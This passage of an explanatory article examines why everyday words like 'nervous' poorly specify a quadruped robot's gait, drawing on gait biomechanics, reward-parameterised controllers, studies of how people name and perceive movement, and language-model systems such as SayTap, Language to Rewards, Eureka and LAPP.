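# Limits of natural-language specification for robot control

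## Gaits, rewards and robot controllers

Natural-language specification for robot control means telling a robot, in ordinary words, what to do and how to move while doing it. A person or a program has to turn the request into numbers that can control the motors, and this step can lose part of what the speaker meant. The loss is easy to see in four-legged robots, because they can cross the same room in many different ways and people have opinions about which one looks right.

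Suppose someone asks a robot dog to walk "nervously", and it trots slowly with its body tipped forward. The person can see immediately that this is wrong, because the walk looks tired, or maybe just careful. But when an engineer asks what to change, the person can only say "more nervous". Users made similar requests in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, for which Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) asked five people to describe two expressive behaviours each for a small quadruped. The requests included "fearful", "nervous" and "playful". The robot's controller needs to be given legs, speeds and angles, and none of these words specifies them.

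### What a gait consists of

A gait is a repeating pattern of leg movement, defined by the order and timing of the footfalls. Three gaits appear often in work on robot dogs.

| Gait | Feet that land together | Feet that land together next |
|---|---|---|
| Trot | front left and rear right | front right and rear left |
| Pace | front left and rear left | front right and rear right |
| Bound | front left and front right | rear left and rear right |

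Animals trot, pace and bound. *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion* (Lee and Harris, 2018) describes the trot as the most common symmetrical gait at intermediate speeds, with a supporting leg on each side to stop the body rolling. The pace lacks that support, but it keeps the fore and hind legs of long-legged animals such as camels from interfering with each other. Deer and goats bound on steep ground or as a display.

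Gaits are less distinct than their names suggest. Biologists measure the delay between a hind footfall and the next footfall of the front leg on the same side, as a fraction of the stride (one full cycle of the legs). *A Review of Biomechanical Gait Classification* gives a range of 0.44 to 0.56 for diagonal gaits such as the trot and −0.06 to 0.06 for the pace, but an animal or a robot can also move with a delay between these ranges. Hildebrand, whose gait classification researchers still use, thought that a trained observer could tell two ways of moving apart by eye once they differed by 10 to 15 percentage points on such a scale, according to a passage quoted in *Human Quadrupeds, Primate Quadrupedalism, and Uner Tan Syndrome*. An untrained observer presumably needs a larger difference. Clark and colleagues assume that most people could not tell a pace from a trot at all, but they did not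 test this.

Footfall order also leaves out much of what defines a gait. People walk and run with the same evenly spaced left-right sequence, but the two differ in duty factor, the share of the stride that each foot spends on the ground. In human running it drops below one half, so there are moments with no foot down. A robot dog's speed, body pitch (how far it tips nose-up or nose-down) and step frequency (how many times a second each foot lands) also vary continuously. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a controller that accepts step frequencies from 1.5 to 4 per second and pitch angles up to 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees, in either direction.

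*Duty Factor Predicts Robust Constrained Quadrupedal Locomotion Across Gait Types* (Zhu, Ologan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a gait's name specifies little about the gait. Its learned controller trots at duty factors from 0.50 to 0.75. In a separate simulation that compared walking with trotting at matched duty factors, gait type no longer significantly predicted how well the robot recovered from small disturbances. The simulation measured stability rather than appearance, so it does not show that duty factor matters more than gait type to someone watching. But a user who says "trot" still leaves the speed, pitch, step frequency and duty factor unspecified.

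### How a controller produces a gait

A robot's policy is a learned function that turns what the robot senses into motor commands. On the robots discussed here, it is a neural network. The one in *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is typical. Fifty times a second, it takes in the joint positions and velocities, the body's rotation, the direction of gravity and the user's commands, and outputs a target angle for each of the robot's twelve joints, three on each of its four legs. A simple feedback loop then drives each motor towards its target.

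A trajectory is one recorded stretch of this behaviour, as states and actions over time:

τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T)

Here, s is the robot's state at one time step, a is the action the policy chose, and T is the length of the recording. The person watching the nervous dog sees a trajectory only from the outside, as a robot crossing the floor.

Engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour at each time step, rather than programming its footsteps. The policy, a neural network that controls the robot, then improves by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). Thousands of simulated robots may try actions at once, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the network towards actions that led to higher total scores. When the totals stop rising, the engineers copy the network to the real robot.

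Training determines whatever the reward function leaves open. For example, a reward for moving at one metre per second does not constrain which legs move together or how high the body sits. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, observe that in most learned controllers the gait emerges from training, usually as a trot on flat ground, and the user cannot command it.

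Engineering criteria don't single out one right gait either. Bellegarda and Ijspeert compared 11 gaits in simulation on seven kinds of terrain. Each gait was best for some combination of terrain, speed and measure (energy use, steadiness of the body, smoothness of the joints). The trot kept the body steadiest in more than half of the cases but used the least energy in only about a quarter. The word "nervous" does not name a measurable physical quantity, and even criteria that do can favor different gaits.

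A direct remedy is to write a separate reward for each gait and train a separate policy on it. Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridge the Gap* for a robot that had to cross a swaying bridge. They altered one term of the reward to penalise departures from a trot, a pace or a bound, added two less constrained styles, and trained each style under three conditions, which made 15 policies. They also tried to train a pronk, in which all four feet land at once, but the gait reverted to something like a trot during training. For the person with the nervous dog, this approach would require a new reward and a new training run after every complaint. Training has become fast, but even the 15 minutes or so that Tang and colleagues needed on a single graphics processor is a long wait between attempts at a walk.

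### One policy for many rewards

The alternative is to train a single policy on a family of reward functions that share one formula and differ only in a few numbers. These numbers, the reward parameters ω, determine which behaviour the formula favours. During training, the program repeatedly draws random values of ω, feeds them to the policy along with the sensor readings, and scores the resulting movement with r_ω, the reward function for those values. Over many draws, the network learns which movements score highly for different values of ω. The result is a task-conditioned policy, π(a | s, ω), whose actions depend on both the state s and ω. After training, changing ω changes the gait without altering the network.

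Margolis and Agrawal's 2022 policy takes eight numbers that specify how the robot should move, in addition to the velocity command. Three of them set the timing between pairs of feet, so that (0.5, 0, 0) gives a trot, (0, 0.5, 0) a bound and (0, 0, 0.5) a pace, and values in between are allowed. The others include body height. When the robot had to pass under a bar 22 centimetres off the ground, the operator lowered the height setting and it crawled through, although its training had contained no bars. A comparison policy without these inputs had learned only one body height and could not get the robot under the bar. However, the constraints on gait made the robot worse at sprinting on flat ground.

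Newer controllers cover more gaits. Bellegarda and Ijspeert run all 11 from one policy, and *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that switches among five, with a success rate above 99 per cent in simulation. Both methods leave the gait out of the reward. A network of artificial oscillators supplies the rhythm, and the policy adapts the movement around it. The user still has a gait setting that can change while the robot walks.

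This works only for settings the policy has learned well, and some gaits are harder to learn than others. Tang and colleagues kept the proportions of gaits roughly equal throughout training, because otherwise the controller could end up learning only the easy ones.

### Five numbers and a weighted sum

Clark and colleagues built their controller for Language-Guided Preference Learning (LGPL), a method in which a language model proposes gaits and the user ranks them. It has just five reward parameters:

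ω = (speed, pitch, trot, pace, bound)

The last three components of ω are indicators, 1 for the gait in use and 0 for the other two. With speed in metres per second and pitch in radians, a level trot at half a metre per second is (0.5, 0, 1, 0, 0). A pace at the same speed with the body tipped by about 11 degrees is (0.5, 0.2, 0, 1, 0). While a program is estimating ω from a user's feedback, the indicators can take values between 0 and 1. Before the robot moves, the largest becomes 1 and the others become 0.

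The reward function is a weighted sum with one term for each parameter:

r_ω(s, a) = α₁φ₁(s, a, ω₁) + α₂φ₂(s, a, ω₂) + … + α₅φ₅(s, a, ω₅)

Each φ measures one aspect of the movement against its parameter, and each α is a fixed weight that sets how much that aspect counts. The pitch term is the easiest to follow. Clark and colleagues use the squared difference between the target pitch ρ, which is the second number in ω, and the actual pitch ρ_t at time t:

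φ₂ = (ρ − ρ_t)²

This quantity grows as the robot strays from the target. Because training maximises the reward, the weight α₂ has to be negative for the term to work as a penalty. Margolis and Agrawal, for example, gave the same squared term a weight of −0.1. With that weight, the same movement earns a different reward if one number in ω, the target pitch, changes. Suppose the body stays at a pitch of 0.05 radians. If the target is also 0.05, the penalty is zero. If the target is 0.25, the difference is 0.2, its square is 0.04, and the penalty is 0.004 at every time step, which adds up to 1 over five seconds at 50 steps a second.

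For the gait terms, Clark and colleagues drew on Tang and colleagues, who write a gait as a grid of zeros and ones. The grid has a row for each foot and a column for each time step, with 1 for a foot on the ground and 0 for a foot in the air. At every step, Tang and colleagues' reward function compares the grid with the robot's actual contacts and subtracts the fraction of feet in the wrong state, so an error in one foot out of four lowers the reward by 0.25. Their full reward has eight terms, several of which are unrelated to what a user might ask for and keep the body steady and the motors from jerking.

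Another approach is to keep the targets fixed and vary their weights. *PROMO* (2026) describes a single policy on a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, that takes the relative importance of several objectives as input. A heavy weight on following the speed command produced large foot movements, while a heavy weight on efficiency produced compact, low steps. *PROMO* calls these weights "preferences", but they are settings that somebody enters, not judgements about which of two walks looks better.

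### What the user wants, and how to say it

In this picture, one of the possible settings, the intended parameters ω*, matches what the user means by "nervous". The robot does not have these values, and the user does not know them in any form they could type in.

With only five numbers, it is not safe to assume that such a setting exists. Clark and colleagues report that in their initial experiments these five could express a broad variety of the gaits users wanted, but the five do not include step frequency, duty factor or body height. In Tang and colleagues' pattern generator, a pace has a cycle half as long as a trot's, so the robot takes about twice as many steps per second, and a bound has its ground contact cut to 60 per cent of the usual share. If Clark and colleagues kept those settings, their users could not change which legs move together without also changing the rhythm. A user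 who associates nervousness with quick little steps, but dislikes the sway of a pace, would then find no ω that fits.

There are two main ways for a user to set ω without typing in numbers. With an instruction, the user describes the movement in words, and a program, now usually a language model, translates the words into a value of ω. With preference feedback, the user watches two or more trajectories and picks the best or ranks them, and a program estimates ω from those judgements.

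Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, distinguish what-level instructions, which specify the task, from how-level instructions, which specify how to carry it out. In their robot-arm example, "put the carrot on the plate" is what-level and "grasp the carrot by its green end" is how-level. For the robot dog, "walk to the door" is what-level and "nervously" is how-level.

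Park and colleagues' definition of the how-level part does not fit expressive gaits perfectly. They define it as information that helps the robot accomplish the task, such as a good place to grasp a carrot, but walking nervously does not help a robot reach the door. With an expressive gait, the user asked for the manner itself, so a robot can reach the door every time and still fail the request.

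## Why people struggle to describe how something moves

A user who wants a robot dog to walk nervously has to see how it walks now, notice what is wrong, and put that into words. People lose a good deal of detail in these steps, before the machine receives any instruction, and a language model or controller can lose more afterwards. Psychologists, linguists and a group of biophysicists who studied horse paintings have measured some of the loss in people.

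### What people see of a walking animal

Most four-legged animals put their feet down in the same order when they walk: left hind, left front, right hind, right front. A picture of a walking horse can therefore show a combination of leg positions that never occurs. In *Cavemen Were Better at Depicting Quadruped Walking than Modern Artists* (2012), Horvath, Farkas and colleagues looked for such combinations in 1,000 paintings, drawings, reliefs and statues.

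The researchers divided a horse's walking stride into eight phases, split a drawing of each phase into a front half and a hind half, and paired the front halves with the hind halves. Of the 60 pairings they counted, only 16 occur in a real walk, so an artist who picked leg positions at random would be wrong 73.3 per cent of the time (44 out of 60). They then matched each work of art to the nearest pairing.

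| Pictures and statues | Number | Share with wrong leg positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prehistoric | 39 | 46.2% |
| Later, but before 1887 | 272 | 83.5% |
| After 1887 | 686 | 57.9% |
| Random choice of legs | – | 73.3% |

In 1887 the photographer Eadweard Muybridge published *Animal Locomotion*, a collection of picture sequences showing each phase of a stride. Horvath and colleagues credit Muybridge and the spread of photography for the later improvement in how artists depicted walking animals. This fits the idea that the unaided eye cannot follow the feet, although art changed in many other ways after 1887. Even with photographs available, specialists still made mistakes. In an earlier study of 307 museum specimens, toys and illustrations, Horvath's group found errors in 63.6 per cent of the walking animals in anatomy textbooks.

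Artists before 1887 positioned the legs correctly less often than someone guessing at random, who would be right about a quarter of the time. Poor observation therefore cannot fully explain their errors. Horvath and colleagues suggest that these artists may have copied earlier, mistaken pictures.

The figures are also weaker evidence about perception than they seem. They come from pictures rather than descriptions, and nobody could ask the artists what they intended. Some artists may not have meant to show an ordinary walk. On a cavalry statue, for instance, a raised right forefoot might mean that the rider died in combat. A bronze horse also has to stand up, which rules out some mistakes a painter can make. Before judging an animal's legs, the researchers had to decide from its tail, mane, neck and rider whether it was walking. One prehistoric elephant's legs would be correct for a trot,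 but the researchers counted it as an incorrect walk because elephants do not trot. The prehistoric sample is small, and many of its pictures lack a ground line, so the researchers drew one in.

Artists who lived among horses, and later had photographs to copy, often drew leg positions that no walking horse adopts. A user who watches a robot dog for a few seconds is unlikely to describe its leg movements more accurately. This makes Clark and colleagues' assumption that most people cannot tell a pace from a trot more plausible, but it does not confirm it, because drawing legs correctly is harder than noticing that two walks differ. A user who doesn't know which feet land together may still see at once that one walk looks stiffer than the other.

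### What verbs keep and leave out

Malt, Gennari and colleagues (2008), in *Talking About Walking*, tested how closely verbs match what people see. They filmed a student on a treadmill and prepared 24 clips that varied in speed and slope. Some participants sorted the clips by how similar the movements looked, and speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese named the movements. All four languages had a sharp boundary between walking and running, in the same place where the sorters saw a break.

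The boundary between walking and running reflects a real change in how the body moves. A walker swings over the planted leg like a pendulum, while a runner bounces. People on a treadmill switch abruptly from one to the other.

There is no such break within walking or within running, and the finer verbs overlapped. English speakers tended to keep "jog" for slow runs and "sprint" for the fastest. Across the same 24 clips, only two verbs were ever the most common answer in Japanese, compared with seven in Dutch. The robot dog's speed and pitch vary smoothly, as speed does within running, so nothing in the movement marks where one word should stop and the next begin.

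A treadmill allows little besides walking and running, so for *Human locomotion in languages* (2013), Malt, Ameel and colleagues had a student with dance training act out a much wider range of movements, from tiptoeing to goose-stepping. They kept 36 clips that contrasted clearly. For each of the same four languages, 22 to 30 speakers typed the word or phrase that best described each clip.

| Language | Names that were the most common answer for at least one clip | Average share of speakers who gave a clip's most common name |
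|---|---|---|
| English | 14 | 60% |
| Dutch | 11 | 52% |
| Japanese | 7 | 60% |
| Spanish | 5 | 74% |

A large vocabulary did not produce agreement. Spanish speakers agreed most, because they relied on a handful of conventional verbs. Two English speakers would give a clip the same name about 44 per cent of the time, and two Dutch speakers 36 per cent. Agreement would probably have been lower if the researchers had not already dropped one of any two clips that looked alike, such as an amble and a saunter.

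The most common English answer was "walk" for 15 of the 36 clips, including ones that the researchers had labelled trudge, strut, swagger and slink. This is partly because the researchers ignored modifiers when counting, so they recorded "walking lightly with her arms swinging" as "walk".

People notice differences in movement that their verbs don't express. Other speakers of the four languages sorted the same clips by physical similarity, and the four groups' results correlated at 0.75 or higher, although one language had 5 names for the clips and another had 14. How often two clips shared a name accounted for only 31 to 41 per cent of the variation in how similar they looked. The sorters separated movement on the spot from movement forward, but none of the four languages had a name that marked this distinction. None of the verbs people used depended on speed alone, so a user who wants to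 specify speed, the first of the robot dog's five reward parameters, has to add it to the verb.

Even when distinguishing walking from running, speakers of the same language can use a verb differently. Malt and colleagues mention unpublished data in which Belgian speakers of Dutch use *lopen* mainly for running, while speakers in the Netherlands use it mainly for walking. A robot that takes commands in Dutch would therefore need to account for the speaker's regional usage.

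In *Where are the Concepts?*, Malt, Gennari and colleagues argue more generally that a word's meaning covers only selected parts of an experience. They cite work in which speakers of different languages grouped household containers differently by name but judged their similarity in much the same way. If the same is true of movement, a user's choice of verb is a poor guide to how much the user noticed.

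### What people add to the verb

Verbs are only part of a description. For *Manners of human gait*, Slobin, Ibarretxe-Antuñano and colleagues (2014) filmed people moving about on streets, on a campus and at home, and staged some of the scenes. They asked speakers of five languages to name the movement in each of 34 clips with a single verb, as specifically as possible, and left space for a fuller description. The 22 English speakers used 74 different verbs and fixed expressions, while the 23 Basque speakers used 27.

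A small vocabulary does not by itself prevent a detailed description, because speakers with fewer verbs made up much of the difference with phrases. Basque speakers invented expressions on the spot, such as moving like a snake or like Heidi. For the clips of adults walking, Slobin and colleagues counted both expressive verbs, such as "shuffle", and modified basic verbs, such as "walk dragging the feet". English speakers averaged 11.2 of these and Basque speakers 9.2, a much smaller gap than for verbs alone.

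The details people chose to add are a bigger problem for someone setting a robot's gait. In English, 53 per cent of the modifiers described the walker's attitude, with words such as "confidently" or "dejectedly". Only 12 per cent described speed and 4 per cent described posture, the categories closest to the robot dog's speed and pitch. An English speaker is therefore likely to describe how the walker seems to feel, with a word like "nervous", and somebody else has to work out what the body should do.

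This may be more a habit of English speakers than of people in general. Polish speakers used 36 per cent of their modifiers for posture and 16 per cent for attitude. But the percentages come from just ten speakers of each language, and Slobin and colleagues found no cultural or grammatical reason for the difference.

Some distinctions between verbs may not correspond to any visible difference in movement. "Saunter", "stroll" and "amble" may differ in what the speaker thinks of the walker rather than in how the legs move. If so, a robot could perform all three with the same movement, and an engineer asked for a saunter instead of a stroll would have nothing to change.

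### Telling two movements apart and naming one

A person may see that two walks differ but be unable to say how fast either one is. People are much better at telling whether two things differ, which psychologists call discrimination, than at correctly labeling one thing presented alone, which they call absolute identification.

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) collected early measurements of absolute identification and expressed them in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options.

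In one of these experiments, listeners heard a single tone and had to identify it by its assigned number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter added, the answers never carried more than about 2.5 bits of information, which corresponds to six tones. Spreading the tones further apart hardly helped. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another could not identify all ten together.

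When two tones are played in succession, most listeners can hear a 1 per cent difference in frequency in the middle of this experiment's range, which ran from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second. If this held throughout, the range would contain about 440 distinguishable tones, but a listener can reliably label only six.

Miller found similar results for other simple attributes, such as loudness, saltiness and the size of squares. The average was 2.6 bits, or about six or seven categories. His closest example to a robot with its nose tipped down is a sloping line. Observers who saw the line for five seconds conveyed 3.3 bits about its direction, enough to distinguish about ten angles. A walking robot's pitch is presumably harder to judge because the robot bobs up and down.

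Things that differ in several ways at once are easier to identify, but each added difference contributes less information than it would alone. Listeners conveyed 2.5 bits when they judged pitch alone and 2.3 bits when they judged loudness alone. When they judged both at once, they conveyed 3.1 bits, less than the combined 4.8. Observers judging the position of a dot in a square conveyed 4.6 bits, although separate horizontal and vertical judgements would add up to 6.5.

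Psychologists still disagree about why identification is so poor. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) propose that people label each item by how it differs from the one before it, rather than by using lasting memories of how large or loud things are. If so, a user who watches a single walk lacks a good basis for naming its speed, but one who has just watched another walk can at least say which was faster. The later paper *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents evidence against this explanation. In rival models, people compare each item with examples stored in memory.

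The dispute leaves the gap between identification and discrimination in place, but it may not be permanent. People with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones, and Miller said he could not explain how. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues examined how far practice can raise the usual limit in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*. None of these experiments used gaits, so the size of the gap for a robot dog's gaits is unknown.

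### Knowing more than one can say

Miller noted that people can identify several hundred faces and suggested that this is because faces differ in so many ways. Walks also differ in many ways, so people may well recognise a nervous walk as easily as a face, and have as much trouble explaining how they do it.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of understanding tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell", and faces were one of his main examples. He explained that we rely on the details of a face without attending to them, because we are attending to the whole face. In the same way, the user attends to the nervousness of the walk and relies on the step frequency, the pitch and perhaps the duty factor without noticing them separately. People who wear a powered exoskeleton or a prosthetic leg may also know how a step feels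 without noticing the details that make it feel that way.

Miller's listeners knew that they were judging pitch but could not identify it precisely enough. A user with tacit knowledge may not even know which attribute to judge, so asking them to be more specific may only produce another word for the same impression, such as "jumpier" or "more on edge".

Polanyi thought it was possible to communicate tacit knowledge. He described a police method in which a witness picks out pictures of noses, mouths and other features that match a face the witness cannot describe. Together, the chosen pictures make a reasonable likeness. The witness only has to recognise the right pictures, but someone else has to supply them.

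Polanyi's argument is philosophical, though, and gives no way to measure how much of a person's knowledge of a particular gait is tacit. Some of that knowledge may stop being tacit once somebody points it out. For example, a user who has been shown what pitch means and has seen it change while everything else stays the same may be able to ask for less of it.

### How many bits a description carries

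A rough count shows how much a verb leaves open. Suppose that the robot dog has 3 gaits, 20 speeds and 10 pitches. Together these make 600 settings, and picking out one of them takes 9.2 bits:

log₂(3 × 20 × 10) = log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2

The seven Dutch verbs from the treadmill study carry at most 2.8 bits:

log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8

If each verb covered an equal share of the settings, the right verb would still leave about 86 of them.

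The real figure is lower than 2.8 bits, because that number assumes that speakers use all seven verbs equally often and always agree. In the wider study, only 52 per cent of Dutch speakers, on average, gave a clip its most common name. Suppose that speakers used the seven verbs with this much agreement, and that their other answers fell evenly on the remaining six. A verb would then carry only about 0.6 bits:

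log₂ 7 − H(0.52) − 0.48 × log₂ 6 ≈ 2.8 − 1.0 − 1.2 ≈ 0.6

Here H(0.52), about 1 bit, is the uncertainty over whether a speaker gives the usual verb, and the last term is the uncertainty over which other verb they give instead. Real speakers probably disagree mostly over similar verbs, such as "jog" and "run", which loses less information. The true value should lie between 0.6 and 2.8 bits.

Most users would say more than a verb. For a generous estimate, suppose the user can name the right gait (1.6 bits), describe speed as well as people judge the average attribute in Miller's review (2.6 bits), and describe pitch as well as they judge the slope of a line (3.3 bits). These add up to 7.5 bits. But when people judged two attributes together in Miller's examples, they conveyed only about 60 to 70 per cent of the sum of what they conveyed judging each alone. With the same loss, speed and pitch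 together would carry 3.6 to 4.2 bits instead of 5.9, and the whole description 5.2 to 5.8. This would narrow the 600 settings to roughly 11 to 17.

That result is much better than with a verb alone, but it depends on the user thinking in terms of gait, speed and pitch, and a user who says "nervous" has named none of them.

The result also depends on the number 600, which is arbitrary. A user who can't see the difference between neighbouring speeds does not need 20 of them. If people could distinguish only 5 speeds and 4 pitches, only 60 settings would matter, and 5.9 bits would be enough to specify one. The generous description would then be almost enough. How much a description falls short depends on how finely people can distinguish robot gaits, which the studies of naming and identification did not measure.

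### Exact language for movement

An English sentence can identify a single controller setting, as "Trot at 0.5 metres per second with the nose 11 degrees down" does. If the user and the robot shared a numbered list of the 600 settings, the words "four hundred and seventeen" would be enough. Clark and colleagues, who built the controller with five reward parameters, describe language as fundamentally low-resolution, which is wrong as a claim about language in general.

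Experts have also built precise vocabularies for movement. Dressage riders distinguish collected, working, medium and extended trots, which differ mainly in how much ground each stride covers while the rhythm stays the same. Most other people would call all four a "trot". Choreographers can write down a whole dance in Labanotation, which Rudolf Laban published in 1928. The score runs up the page in columns for different parts of the body. A symbol's shape shows the direction of a movement, its shading the height, and its length the duration. Tang and colleagues' grid of foot contacts is a much simpler notation of the same kind.

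These systems are exact because the people who use them have learned what to look for. A choreographer who writes a score already knows which leg moves, in which direction and for how long. The owner of the robot dog could quickly learn to read a pitch angle, but would still not know which angle makes the dog look nervous.

Using numbers does not remove this difficulty. In one experiment Miller reviewed, observers judged the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others chose from the positions the experimenters were using. Both groups conveyed about 3.25 bits, enough to distinguish nine or ten positions. The extra numbers made the answers look more precise without making the judgements any finer. Similarly, a user who asks for a pitch of 13 degrees may mean anything from 8 to 18.

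Clark and colleagues cite *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues of ways to train AI systems on people's judgements. The survey supports only part of their claim. It says that language conveys a lot of information and so reduces ambiguity about what a person wants. But it adds that people speak imprecisely and cultures use words differently, which makes it hard to work out a reward function from what somebody said. It also notes that comparisons do not show how strongly a person prefers one option to another.

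The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that everyday words for how something moves are imprecise when they come from people who have not studied movement. Clark and colleagues had such people in mind, and requests such as "playful" and "fearful" fit the claim well. The narrower claim also means that a richer vocabulary would help some users more than others. A dog trainer who wants shorter, quicker steps may only need to learn which setting controls them. Someone who knows only that the walk looks wrong needs help working out what they want before any vocabulary can help.

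## Setting a gait from an instruction with a language model

Since 2023, several groups have used language models to turn a user's instruction into robot movement. The model writes the movement settings directly, writes the reward function, or compares recordings of the robot and picks the one that fits the instruction better. All three approaches can produce a trot on request. "Walk nervously" is harder, partly because of how each system works and partly because it is hard to tell from "nervously" what a particular user wants.

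### Writing the footfalls

Language models are poor at producing joint angles and motor torques, which people seldom write about. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem in SayTap by having GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, write a speed and a grid of foot contacts. Their trained controller then worked out the joint angles. Each digit in the grid covers a fiftieth of a second, and a 1 means that the foot is on the ground. For a slow trot, the speed is 0.5 metres per second and the grid looks like this:

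| Foot | Contact with the ground over one cycle |
|---|---|
| Front left | `11111111111111111000000000` |
| Front right | `00000000011111111111111111` |
| Rear left | `00000000011111111111111111` |
| Rear right | `11111111111111111000000000` |

Diagonal feet have identical rows, which makes this a trot. Each foot is down for 17 of the 26 steps, a duty factor of 0.65, and the cycle lasts 0.52 seconds. This grid is one of three worked examples in Tang and colleagues' prompt, the text that the model receives along with the user's instruction, so they chose the duty factor and cycle length, which the words "trot slowly" do not determine. The rest of the prompt defines the three gaits, lists five allowed speeds and explains the format.

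Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 25 commands, five times each, and checked its grids with small programs. Twenty commands named the movement directly, such as "bound forward fast". The other five described less usual movements, such as walking on three legs with the rear right foot always in the air. GPT-4 wrote a correct grid almost every time. The exception was a trot that includes a moment with all four feet off the ground, which it got right once in five attempts. In one attempt it added a fifth row of zeros, apparently to represent the missing moment in the air.

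GPT-4 did better with the grid than with two other kinds of output. When it could only choose from five named gaits, it failed all of the unusual commands. When it had to set the parameters of a sine wave for each foot, its overall accuracy was the lowest of the three. These results are three years old, and a newer model might well manage the sine waves.

Five other commands did not mention a gait. When told about a picnic, the robot jumped up and down, and when told to act as if the ground were very hot, it paced fast with its feet barely touching the floor. Tang and colleagues judged that the reactions mostly matched expectations, but they did not ask other viewers. They had written in the prompt that bounding "gives a happy feeling", so the model did not have to connect happiness with bounding by itself. The prompt contains no such hint for nervousness.

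SayTap cannot convey details that its grid and speed do not specify, such as body pitch and height, so the model cannot make the robot crouch or tip its nose down to look nervous. A robot trotting at 0.5 metres per second also cannot go slightly faster, because the next allowed speed is 1.0. The grid can also describe gaits that the controller cannot handle. Trots had cycles of 0.48 to 0.56 seconds during training, and a request for much quicker steps could lead the model to write a grid that the controller was not trained on. Tang and colleagues needed expert knowledge and trial and error to decide which grids to train on.

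Later work has aimed at a wider range of movements, as with *QuadFM* (2026), a dataset for generating and controlling quadruped motion from text. Its developers plan to add clarifying questions, corrections from people while the robot moves, and studies of whether people recognise what a movement is meant to express.

### Writing the reward

A grid of footfalls describes the robot's movements fairly directly, but people tend to ask for results, such as "stand up", rather than movements of particular joints. Reward functions also describe results, so *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to set the numbers in a reward function and leaves the movements to a separate program.

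The translation has two stages. In the first, GPT-4 fills in a template that describes the movement in plain English, choosing between options and supplying numbers. In the second, it turns this description into code that sets the reward:

R(s, a) = −[w₁n₁(r₁(s, a, ψ₁)) + w₂n₂(r₂(s, a, ψ₂)) + …]

Each r measures how far the robot is from a target ψ, n turns that distance into a non-negative penalty, and w is the penalty's weight. The targets ψ serve the same purpose as the reward parameters ω of the robot dog. If the user says "crouch", the model might write a target body height of 0.2 metres.

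Yu and colleagues used a planner with this reward instead of training a policy on it. The planner searched for a short sequence of actions with a high score, the robot carried out the first action, and the planner searched again from the new position. A changed reward therefore took effect almost at once, so a user could watch the result and ask for a correction.

The system reliably completed 90 per cent of 17 simulated tasks, nine for a quadruped and eight for a robot arm with a dexterous hand. A comparison system, in which the language model could only combine ready-made skills, completed 50 per cent. The quadruped's tasks included sitting, rolling over, turning towards the sunrise and walking on its hind legs. It is easier for an observer to judge whether a robot is sitting or facing east than whether it is walking the way a particular user had in mind.

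The numbers are the least reliable part of a gait set from an instruction. The user said "crouch", and the model chose 0.2 metres from its general knowledge of how robots and animals move. The template and the list of reward terms, which Yu and colleagues wrote in advance, can also lose part of the instruction's meaning. If neither can express trembling, the model has to turn a request to tremble into something else, such as a low body or short steps.

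Later systems, such as Text2Reward and Eureka, removed the fixed list of terms and had the model write the whole reward function as code. Eureka also tests and revises its functions. When Jian, Wei and colleagues ran Eureka for their own experiments, a language model read the simulator's source code and wrote 16 reward functions. The program trained a policy on each, and the model used the results to write the next 16, for a total of 80 over five rounds. A search like this needs a measure of which policy did best. An engineer can easily write one for running at a given speed. For a nervous walk, somebody would first have to define how to score nervousness, which is the problem the language model was supposed to solve.

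### Ranking recordings against the instruction

A person may recognise a good trot without being able to write a formula for it, and perhaps a language model can recognise one too. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea. The user describes the wanted behaviour once, and the language model then compares recordings of the robot throughout training.

As the policy learns, it produces pairs of short trajectories. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, receives the user's description and each pair of trajectories written as columns of numbers. It labels one trajectory as better, the two as equal, or the two as impossible to compare. A second neural network learns to predict these labels by scoring each moment of movement, a method that works the same way whether a person or a program supplies the labels. The policy then trains on the sum of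 this score and a reward function written by engineers. As the robot improves, the model labels new pairs and the program discards old ones.

The model's standards can change along the way. Early in training, when every robot falls over, a trajectory in which it stands up beats one in which it lies still. Later the model can attend to the gait. To allow for mistakes, Jian and colleagues assumed that 15 per cent of the labels were random:

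P′ = 0.85 × P + 0.15 × 0.5

Here P is the scoring network's probability that one trajectory is better, and P′ is the probability the program compares with the label. Even when P is 1, P′ is only 0.925, which limits how much a single wrong label can change the network.

In one test, Jian and colleagues asked for quicker or slower steps from a simulated Unitree Go2 moving at 1.5 metres per second. They compared their method with Eureka and with the engineers' reward alone, which takes no instruction.

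| Training method | Steps per second, quick steps requested | Steps per second, slow steps requested |
|---|---|---|
| LAPP | 4.54 | 1.67 |
| Eureka | 3.06 | 2.38 |
| Engineers' reward alone | 2.78 | 2.78 |

Jian and colleagues treat the larger changes as better control, but the instruction specified only the direction of the change, not its size. A user who wanted slightly quicker steps might prefer Eureka's 3.06 to LAPP's 4.54, and the experiment included no user who could state a preference.

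They also asked for a bound and measured how far the robot was from one:

error = average over time of |FL − FR| + |RL − RR|

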